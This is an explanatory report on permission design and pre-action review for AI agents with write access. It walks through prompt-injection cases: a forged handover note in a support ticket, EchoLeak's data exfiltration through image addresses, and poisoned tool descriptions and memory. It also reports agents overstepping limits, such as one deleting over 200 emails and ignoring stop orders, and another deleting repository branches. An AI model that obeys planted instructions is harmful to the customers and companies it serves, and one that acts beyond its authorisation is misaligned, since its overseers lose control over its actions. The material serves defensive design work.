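# Pre-action review and permission design for AI agents with write access

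## How an agent with write access acts, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an operation, reading the result and choosing the next one until it finishes a task. Many agents have write access, which is permission to change the state of a system, for instance by editing a file, deleting a database record, sending an email or deploying new software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted 177,436 tools created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that a growing share were built to take actions.

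When a system that only answers questions goes wrong, someone gets a wrong answer and may notice. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports that when a model has tools, manipulating it produces incorrect actions instead of incorrect text, and that broad or long-lived permissions make this worse. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and its international partners issued guidance telling organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks, under strict privilege controls and human oversight.

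A company can restrict an agent with write access before it starts, block a proposed action before it runs, or review the results afterward. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so whether a control helps at all often depends on when it is applied.

### The loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

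The developer writes a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments, and the harness sends this list to the model with the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model for another reply. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

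Suppose a company that sells invoicing software runs a support-ticket agent. The agent can read tickets, update the customer database, push code to the company's repository and send email. A bakery reports that its invoices still go to an old postal address and that the invoice footer misspells "received". A support manager tells the agent to deal with the ticket.

1. The model outputs a call to read the ticket. The harness fetches the ticket and adds its words to the context, the body of text from which the model produces its next reply.
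2. The model outputs a search for the bakery in the customer database, and the harness returns the record.
3. The model outputs an update: customer 2208, postal address, new value. The harness runs it and the row changes.
4. Through a few more calls the agent corrects the footer, pushes the correction to a separate branch of the repository and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch into the main code. A developer has to accept it.
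5. The model outputs an email to the bakery, and the harness sends it.
6. The model writes a closing message to the manager. It contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

At step 3, the address change is still only a few lines of structured text. The harness can hold, alter or discard it before anything reaches the database, so any pre-action review has to happen then. The developer's harness can't always do this review. Anthropic also offers tools that run on its own servers, including web search and code execution, and these have usually finished the operation by the time the developer's software receives the response, which is too late for a check in the harness to stop it.

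The loop also matters for security because, from step 1 onwards, the model reads the bakery's words in the same context as the manager's instruction each time it produces a reply. In this example, the bakery has no motive beyond getting its post.

Write access also changes what counts as the agent's output. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, although every turn still ends with a message. For the bakery's ticket, the output is a changed row, a branch and an email. A manager who reads only the closing message has seen the agent's description of this work but hasn't checked the work itself.

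### Whose authority the agent uses

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for shared computers, and recent work on agents relies heavily on two of them. One is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the rights its present task needs. An agent handling the bakery's ticket needs the right to change one customer's address, push to one branch and email one customer. Giving it a login that covers every customer breaks the rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, which holds whatever made the program misbehave.

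The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Giving an agent a broad credential at the start of a run and never checking its authority again is such a scheme. Surapani and colleagues therefore hold that a system should decide separately whether to permit each tool invocation.

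Most systems in use make this hard because they rely on ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". To open a file, a Unix program gives the file's name, and the operating system checks the permissions of the account the program runs under. The program presents no credential specific to that request. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy. The support agent's database login works the same way. The call in step 3 names a customer and an address but doesn't record on whose behalf the change is made.

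Ambient authority leads to a failure that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), from experience at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

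Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found each inadequate. The compiler could refuse any output file in the system directory, but some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that was not the only sensitive file. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone added the extra permission. "The compiler serves two masters," Hardy wrote, and it could not state which master's authority it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a user who cannot write the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler.

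An agent that works with its owner's credentials is in the same position as the compiler in the original confused deputy example. Suppose a ticket asks for the phone number on another customer's account. The person who wrote the ticket has no right to that record, but the agent does, and the database checks only the agent's login. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. The agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which (user, target) is not in R but (agent, target) is. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent can read the personnel database but the employee cannot.

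That definition covers a known user who asks for more than their rights allow. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also uses the term when an outsider's planted text steers the agent: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In that case, the manager who started the run may hold every right the agent exercises, so comparing the manager's rights with the agent's would not reveal the problem.

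Common software for building agents does little to prevent either case unless developers add checks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the particular values in a call. In a test against a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried it out because the default checks required only that the account number have the right format. These findings apply to the toolkits' default behavior, since developers can add human approval or a rule of their own.

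Researchers disagree about how much of Hardy's remedy carries over. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that the problem disappears if authority can only shrink as one party passes it to the next. The last agent may then use only rights that the person who started the task holds and that were passed on at every step. This solves the salary case, because the employee's own rights do not include the database. It helps much less against a malicious ticket, because authority passes from the manager to the agent and the ticket's author is not part of that chain. The agent therefore keeps every right the manager delegated. Surapani and colleagues accordingly keep two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from, and want the system to check both at every call.

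David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more pessimistic. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a compiler so that it distinguishes between the two parties it serves, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and data. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can reach any tool the agent can reach, to restrict the agent's actions with fixed rules outside the model, and to give up the application if the remaining risk is too high.

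### Four causes of a dangerous action

An attack is only one of the things that can go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which explains an automated reviewer in its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, has the most evidence of these. The agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to do the job. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted to restructure a live database. In an August 2026 ABC News report relayed by the Australian Signals Directorate, an assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also took another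 customer off a waiting list and could not put them back.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. It might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. The support agent would make this kind of mistake if it changed the address of a different bakery with a similar name.

Attackers use prompt injection, planting instructions in a ticket, web page, file or tool result to divert the agent from its user's task. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

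Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action, but what the reviewer has to check depends on the cause. In a case of overreach, the instruction comes from the rightful owner and the credentials are valid, so checking only whether the account may delete the branch will let the deletion through. The reviewer has to compare the action with what the user asked for. With an injected instruction, the reviewer also has to check where the request came from. Least privilege requires neither check, because an agent without permission to delete branches cannot delete them.

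### Points at which a control can act

Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's run where software could intervene: forming a plan, retrieving context, selecting a tool, generating its arguments, committing the action, returning the output and writing the audit record. Four positions relative to the action are enough to compare controls.

| Position | What acts there | The support-ticket agent |
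|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The choice of tools, credentials and sources of text | The database login can change addresses but cannot delete customers |
| Before each action | A fixed rule, a person or a second model passes or blocks the call | The harness holds the email until the manager approves it |
| Around the action | A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a command can reach | The agent edits and tests the invoice footer on a machine with no route to the live database |
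| After the effect | Logs, inspection and reversal | A clerk goes through the day's address changes and restores a wrong one |

Limits set before the run must allow everything the job might require. Support work includes changing addresses, so those limits also allow a change to a wrong address. A check before each action can examine the actual customer and address. A sandbox can contain a bad command whatever its cause, but only if the command runs inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the agent's own command-line tool but not the tools that outside servers provide. Even inside a sandbox, an email tool would need access to the outside world to be useful.

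Inspecting an action after it takes effect shows what really happened, including consequences that nobody could have predicted from the call. But Saltzer and Schroeder, who discussed reliable records of a breach as a possible substitute for preventing it, observed that computer systems rarely used them because a clever attacker could alter the records to hide the breach. Even a perfect record doesn't repair anything. Tallam notes that undoing a committed action takes a second operation that restores the earlier state, and that some actions have no such operation. The bakery's old address is easy to restore if someone kept it. Sending the email is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effect with acceptable effort or expense.

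### Pre-action review and output review

Pre-action review is a check of a proposed tool call, by a person, a model or fixed rules, that must pass before the call runs. One example is a rule that compares the payout account in each call with a list of approved accounts. A manager who watches the agent's log, ready to stop it, is not doing pre-action review, because the calls run whether or not anyone has read them. Choosing the agent's tools before the run is not pre-action review either, because there is no call to check yet.

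Output review means checking an agent's outputs after they are released and its actions after they take effect. It covers changed rows and sent emails as well as the agent's closing message.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives four conditions for putting a check before execution: the event must be observable beforehand, the rule must be definite enough to apply, the interruption must be tolerable in daily work, and a later review must come too late to help. The bakery's address change meets the first three but arguably fails the fourth, since a clerk can correct the address the next day. If the company prints invoices overnight, that correction would come too late, so the change would meet the fourth condition as well.

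Reviewing a pull request before merging it seems to be both output review and pre-action review, because the label depends on which action one means. The agent has already written the code and pushed it to a branch, so the developer who reads it is doing output review of the code. If merging sends the new footer to customers, the developer is also doing pre-action review of the deployment, which cannot happen until they accept the pull request.

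Anthropic's coding agent may edit files inside the project without asking the automated reviewer, because people can review those edits through version control. It may also push to the branch it is working on. The default rules block pushes straight to the main branch and production deployments, and classify both as bypassing review. This arrangement depends on a push to a side branch having no effects of its own. Some repositories run automatic tests on every branch as soon as it is pushed, sometimes with access to passwords for other systems, so the agent's code runs before any developer opens the pull request.

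## How injected text becomes an action

A database can keep commands separate from data. The programmer writes a query with empty slots for the user's text, and the database never treats the text in those slots as part of the command. Language models have no such separation, as David C pointed out, and prompt injection exploits this.

The model receives its rules, the request, the history and any outside text together, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) writes this as u = Π(Γ(C)), where C is the context containing those four parts, Γ is the function that turns C into tokens, Π is the model, and u is the model's next move.

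The sequence does include markers showing where a user's message or a tool result begins, and AI companies train their models to disregard instructions inside tool results. This makes a model less likely to follow such an instruction but doesn't guarantee that it won't, because the markers are also tokens, which the model weighs along with all the others.

In the earliest prompt injections, the attacker was usually the user, typing into the chat. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker instead plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it. The paper compared retrieving such text to running a stranger's program. It demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, using instructions hidden in a web page, and on purpose-built test applications, including an email assistant that passed the malicious message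 on to its user's contacts.

### Where the text comes in

Any text that reaches the model's context can carry an injection. For the support-ticket agent, the obvious channels are tickets and emails, since strangers are supposed to write to it. Web pages and files in a code repository, including code comments, can also carry injections. A repository can also do harm without changing what the model decides to do. In one group of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the attacker's behaviour was in code that the agent fetched and ran during an ordinary setup job.

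Some channels are easier to overlook because their text arrives before the task starts. Tool descriptions reach the model along with the request, so whoever writes one can give the model instructions. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that the description of a simple adding tool could get a coding assistant to read its user's private keys and pass them to the tool as an extra argument. Skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads and is meant to follow for a particular kind of job, carry the same risk.

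Stored memory lets an injection outlast the session in which it arrived. *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes ten attempts to plant false memories in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, five of which succeeded. In all ten, the model's written reasoning either identified a possible injection or questioned whether to save the memories, but this did not reliably stop the model from saving them.

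### One malicious ticket

Suppose the ticket after the bakery's comes from someone who wants to take over another customer's account. They start with an ordinary complaint about a late invoice, then add a passage formatted like an internal handover note. In it, they request a new contact email on the other customer's record and claim that a supervisor has already approved the change.

1. The manager tells the agent to deal with the ticket. The agent calls the tool that reads it, and the harness returns the full text, including the note.
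2. The model produces its next reply from a sequence in which the note sits a little below the manager's request. Often it will ignore the note or report it. Sometimes it will treat the note as part of the job.
3. In that case the model outputs a call to update the other customer's contact email. The call has the right format and the agent's login permits it, so the harness runs it and the row changes.
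4. The attacker asks the company's website for a password reset, which goes to the new address.

The note could instead contain an instruction to include another customer's account history in the reply. The agent would then send private data to the person who opened the ticket. A list of approved recipients wouldn't help, because the agent is supposed to reply to that person.

The harmful update looks just like the bakery's address change. Both new values came from tickets, so checking whether a value came from untrusted text can't distinguish the two updates. The difference is that the bakery was changing its own record. To catch the harmful update before the call runs, a reviewer has to compare the customer in the call with the customer who wrote the ticket.

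Injected text often claims that an action has already been approved. Zhao and colleagues call one version approval-chain spoofing, in which the planted text invents a trail of reviews. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong about two Anthropic models released in September 2026, lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. The harness could look up whether a supervisor had approved the change, but a model with no tool for that can rely only on the note.

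### What makes an injection harmful

Injected text does little damage if the agent has nothing to steal and no way to act. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, introduced the term "lethal trifecta" in June 2025 for three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. With all three, an attacker can tell the agent to find the data and send it. Removing any one prevents the theft.

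The trifecta is about stolen data, and the malicious ticket above can do its damage without any data leaving the company. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, builds on Willison's idea and adds the power to change state. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
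- it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions or some other reliable method to validate them. The support-ticket agent has all three as soon as it opens a ticket, so under Meta's rule it shouldn't run unsupervised.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which at first marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. An agent without access to private data could still read a malicious ticket and push bad code to a public website. Limiting an agent to two of the properties therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The rule also does little to prevent overreach, which doesn't depend on untrusted text.

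### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft and published their account in June 2025.

The attack began with an email to an employee, who didn't have to open it or click on anything. Its instructions were worded as if addressed to the employee, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. Later, when the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, its search retrieved the email along with internal documents. The planted text then led the model to put sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to display the image, it sent that address, including the details, outside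 the company.

Microsoft had two further protections. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that would forward the request to a server the attacker chose. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

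Copilot could send data out without a sending tool because the browser automatically loaded images in its answers. This was the third part of the trifecta, though few people would list image loading among an agent's powers. A reviewer who checked every tool call would have found no outgoing message to block, since the data left when the answer appeared on the screen. To stop the leak, pre-action review would have had to treat displaying the answer as an action.

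### How often attacks succeed

A company can't tell from one disclosed flaw how often its own agent would obey a planted instruction. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often agents do this, and many studies of defences rely on AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel booking service and a bank. Each setting has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting.

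| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Injection scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack workspace | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each AgentDojo scenario, the attacker's text sits inside something the agent reads while doing the user's task. Ordinary code then checks the result, including the final state of the simulated accounts, to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. AgentDojo reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and the attack success rate. It needs the first two figures because an agent that refused to do anything would have an attack success rate of zero. In the original tests, attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents.

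Models have improved since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that Claude models had saturated most public injection benchmarks, scoring too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic now uses a harder benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It extends a large public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) with 28 new scenarios in which participants looked for attacks on leading models. The attacks aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data or making unintended payments. The final set contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

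The rate at which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any model from another company, at 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, and the least robust GPT-5.6 variant, Luna, was at 43.9%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the conditions didn't obviously favour Claude. Claude had no additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

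Anthropic has since released newer models. According to its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported progress in the small model Haiku 5.5 as well. Comparing companies is harder. For an earlier generation of models, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.2 gave no breakdown by type of agent and that Google's documents for Gemini 3 gave only improvements relative to previous models.

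### The same model in a realistic setting

Zhao and colleagues found higher attack success rates in their LivePI benchmark, mostly for reasons outside the model. They installed the personal agent OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance, and ran 169 attacks through different channels. They counted an attack as a success only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was met. Where a goal had a concrete effect, they checked for it in the sent mail, transaction records or security settings.

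| Channel (number of attacks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Repository links (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial posts (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

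Injections sent through group chat succeeded every time on every model. When Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw's code, they found that it labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, but labelled emails and files as tool results. A stranger's messages in the chat therefore had the same authority as the owner's, and training a model to distrust tool results couldn't help.

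This one fault accounts for most of Opus 4.6's 10.7% total, since 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through group chat. Without those 15, the rate would be 3 in 154, or about 2%. The same subtraction for GPT-5.3-Codex leaves 31 in 154, or about 20%, so the choice of model still matters a great deal. The samples are small, especially the four repository attacks, and Zhao and colleagues note that they didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation.

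A company could make the same mistake with its support agent by pasting the ticket into the manager's message instead of returning it as a tool result. Pasted text seems to need special care even with recent models. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists it among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5.

### Attackers who adapt

LivePI and the Gray Swan benchmark both use fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker whose first ticket fails can reword it and keep whatever seemed to work. A model or filter can therefore do well on a fixed test while remaining open to new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences against injection and related attacks, using new attacks designed for each one. Reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded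 more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Anthropic therefore also tests its models against attackers that adapt. It tests coding agents with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with human help. Shade made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and 13 scenarios had at least one success. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% and 23 scenarios. Shade had learned its attacks on earlier models, so the result for Opus 5 may understate how often Shade could succeed after training on Opus 5 itself.

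In the browser test, professional attackers had 10 attempts at each of 129 environments. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had the lowest rate at 0.93%, while the rate for Mythos 5 was 29.7%. The Gray Swan benchmark had ranked these models very differently, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The Gray Swan figures alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a model for a browser agent.

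The Decoder based the headline of *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* on a rate of zero in the same 129 environments. Opus 5 achieved that rate with Anthropic's auto mode, which combines an injection detector with an automated reviewer and is covered in a later section. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

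These adaptive tests are in some ways harsher than real attacks. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they are attacking, and that every failed attempt adds to the risk of detection. But failed attempts only add to that risk if someone looks at them. If the support agent ignores a malicious note and closes the ticket without reporting it, the attacker can send another the next day.

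### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Here p must be the single-attempt rate, which is 0.2% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Its 2.0% rate already covers 15 attempts, so using that as p would count the repetition twice.

| Model | Measured, 1 attempt | Formula, 15 attempts | Measured, 15 attempts | Formula, 100 attempts |
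|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% | 96% |

The formula gives too high a figure for all three models, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one mostly fail together. Averaging the chance of at least one success across easy and hard scenarios always gives a lower figure than applying the formula to the average p. The figures for 100 attempts are probably too high for the same reason.

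In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, Shade made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.6% per attempt, which gives an attacker a 69% chance of succeeding at least once within 15 attempts. The average across all scenarios therefore understates the risk for a company whose agent resembles the weak one.

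When attackers learn from failure, their chance of success, p, rises with each attempt, which pushes the error the other way. A single malicious web page or shared document can also amount to many attempts if many agents read it, so n may be the number of agents exposed, and the attacker may not care which of them obeys.

Willison describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent running on Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent and equally skilled, the chance of any one attempt succeeding would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At 0.05%, an attacker who sent 2,000 messages would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. Willison takes the challenge as a sign that AI companies' training is making injection much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could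 do irreversible damage.

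## Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

A company that buys its model has little influence over how well the model resists planted instructions. It has much more control over the database login that allowed the malicious ticket's update, because it can decide whether the agent may make each tool call.

### The permission decision

A permission check is a function of four inputs:

P(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny

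The tool and arguments come from the model's call. The state is what the harness has recorded independently of the model, such as which customer was logged in when the ticket was opened, or how many emails the agent has sent so far. The policy is a list of rules. "Allow" runs the call, "deny" blocks it, and "ask" holds it until a person decides.

Two rules can match the same call, so a policy needs an order of precedence. Suppose one rule lets the support agent email any customer and another forbids email to customers in a legal dispute. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a permission system for agents, checks every forbidding rule before any allowing rule, so the ban always takes precedence. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) applies the first matching rule in a fixed list. This lets a designer put an exception above a general ban, but a misplaced rule can accidentally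 cancel another.

Both systems use default deny, so they block any call that no rule covers. A default-allow policy blocks only what someone thought to forbid. Hardy's objection to protecting the billing file by name also applies to default allow, and with agents the list of things to forbid grows every time someone connects a new tool.

When Progent denies a tool call, by default it returns an error message explaining the refusal, and the model can try something else. It can also stop the agent or call in the user. Progent lets a company set general rules that hold for every task. It checks these first and consults a task's own rules only about calls that the general rules leave open, so a task's rules can't permit a call that the company has forbidden. A general "allow" also skips the task's rules, so it is suitable only for harmless tools.

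### Three grains of permission

The coarsest kind of permission covers a whole tool. If the support agent may use the database update tool, it may change any field of any customer's record. A finer permission limits the arguments, for instance by allowing changes to postal addresses but not to contact emails. That would stop the malicious ticket as written, but a ticket asking the agent to redirect another customer's post would still succeed. The finest kind covers one named resource for one task, such as letting the agent change the postal address of customer 2208 once while it works on the bakery's ticket.

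*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep the expected tool but change a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. A list of permitted tools can't stop these attacks. When Li and colleagues removed the argument checks from their system, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0% on the ASB benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. The checks had lowered the share of tasks completed under attack by less than one percentage point.

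Li and colleagues also directly compared coarser and finer permissions, using recorded tool calls that they had labelled as legitimate or unauthorised. In the banking tasks, permissions that specified only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised calls. Restricting where argument values could come from reduced this to 85%, tying the permission to a stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6%. Every legitimate call still passed. The size of each reduction depends on the test set, because they had added many calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated an earlier one, and real attacks may contain fewer of these.

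### Credentials

Rules in the harness cover only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run commands might find a database password on the machine and connect directly, so the credential itself should also grant only limited access.

The agent should have its own account instead of using the manager's. The database log then shows which changes the agent made, and the company can cut off the agent without locking out the manager. The company can also keep the account's password from the agent by having the harness hold short-lived tokens, which are strings that a service accepts as proof of permission until they expire. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested tokens that permit deletion only inside one folder. The software issues each token before it calls the model and never shows the model the token, so injected text can't make the model reveal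 it. A variant with single-use tokens rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token.

Many online services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The user approves a set of scopes, which are permissions defined by the service. Scopes are often coarse. Gmail has a scope for sending mail without reading any, but none that restricts the recipients. GitHub's older "repo" scope covers every private repository the user can access. GitHub's newer tokens can be limited to chosen repositories, but not to one branch. A company that wants narrower limits has to add them in the harness or in the service's own settings.

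The company could also let the agent use only rights that both the agent and the person making the request hold, in line with Tallam's proposal. The manager's rights are too broad to stop a malicious ticket, so for customer data the company should use the rights of whoever opened the ticket. The bakery can change only its own address on the company's website, and the agent could work under the same restriction. The agent would still need separate rights to push code, since no customer has them.

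### A permission set for the support-ticket agent

These rules implement the finest-grained permissions. "The account" means the customer account that was logged in when the ticket was opened.

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the current ticket | Allow |
| Search or read customer records | Allow for the account; deny for any other |
| Change a postal address | Allow once for the account; deny for any other |
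| Change a contact email or payment details | Ask for the account; deny for any other |
| Push code | Allow to a new branch if only invoice templates change; otherwise deny |
| Open a pull request | Allow |
| Send email | Allow one message to the account's address as it stood before the ticket; otherwise deny |
| Anything else, including deleting a customer | Deny |

Every call for the bakery's ticket passes. With the malicious ticket, the call to change another customer's contact email fails because the record belongs to a different account. The note's claim that a supervisor approved the change makes no difference, since the rule doesn't depend on the ticket's text.

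In the other version of the attack, the note asked the agent to include another customer's history in its reply. The agent is still allowed to reply to the attacker, but it can't read the history, so it has nothing private to send. Because the read rule prevents this leak, it would be a mistake to treat reading as harmless and restrict only the calls that change something.

Under these rules, an attacker could still get the agent to promise a refund in its reply, or to push an offensive footer to a side branch for a developer to find. The rules also require the company to know who opened the ticket. The harness has to take this from the login, because anyone can write a false name in a ticket, and senders can forge email addresses. The rules also delay some honest customers, because someone with two accounts who wants a new address on both will have to wait for a person to change the second.

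### Why the rule has to be outside the model

These rules can fail if they are only written into the agent's instructions, though that would be easier. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the personal agent OpenClaw to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, as TechBriefly (2026) reported. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue sent messages ordering it to stop, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the computer it was on.

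No attacker was involved, so this was overreach. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to move from there to the full inbox, which was too large for her instructions to hold. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects". When a conversation outgrows the model's context, the harness compacts it by replacing the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer receives it. A rule in the harness that held every deletion for approval would have survived compaction, because it would not have been part of the conversation. Yue's orders to stop had the same weakness as her original instruction, since both were only messages to the model.

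Leong found that a model's own restraint can contribute little. The experiment, first published in August 2026 and corrected in October, gave four models a tool for deleting files and put a forged record in their context. Without a token authorising the deletion, GPT-4.1-mini still attempted it in 99.4% of trials, and GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted it in all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The software that ran the tools checked for a token and rejected every unauthorised attempt. When the three GPT models did have authorisation, about 98% of their deletions went through.

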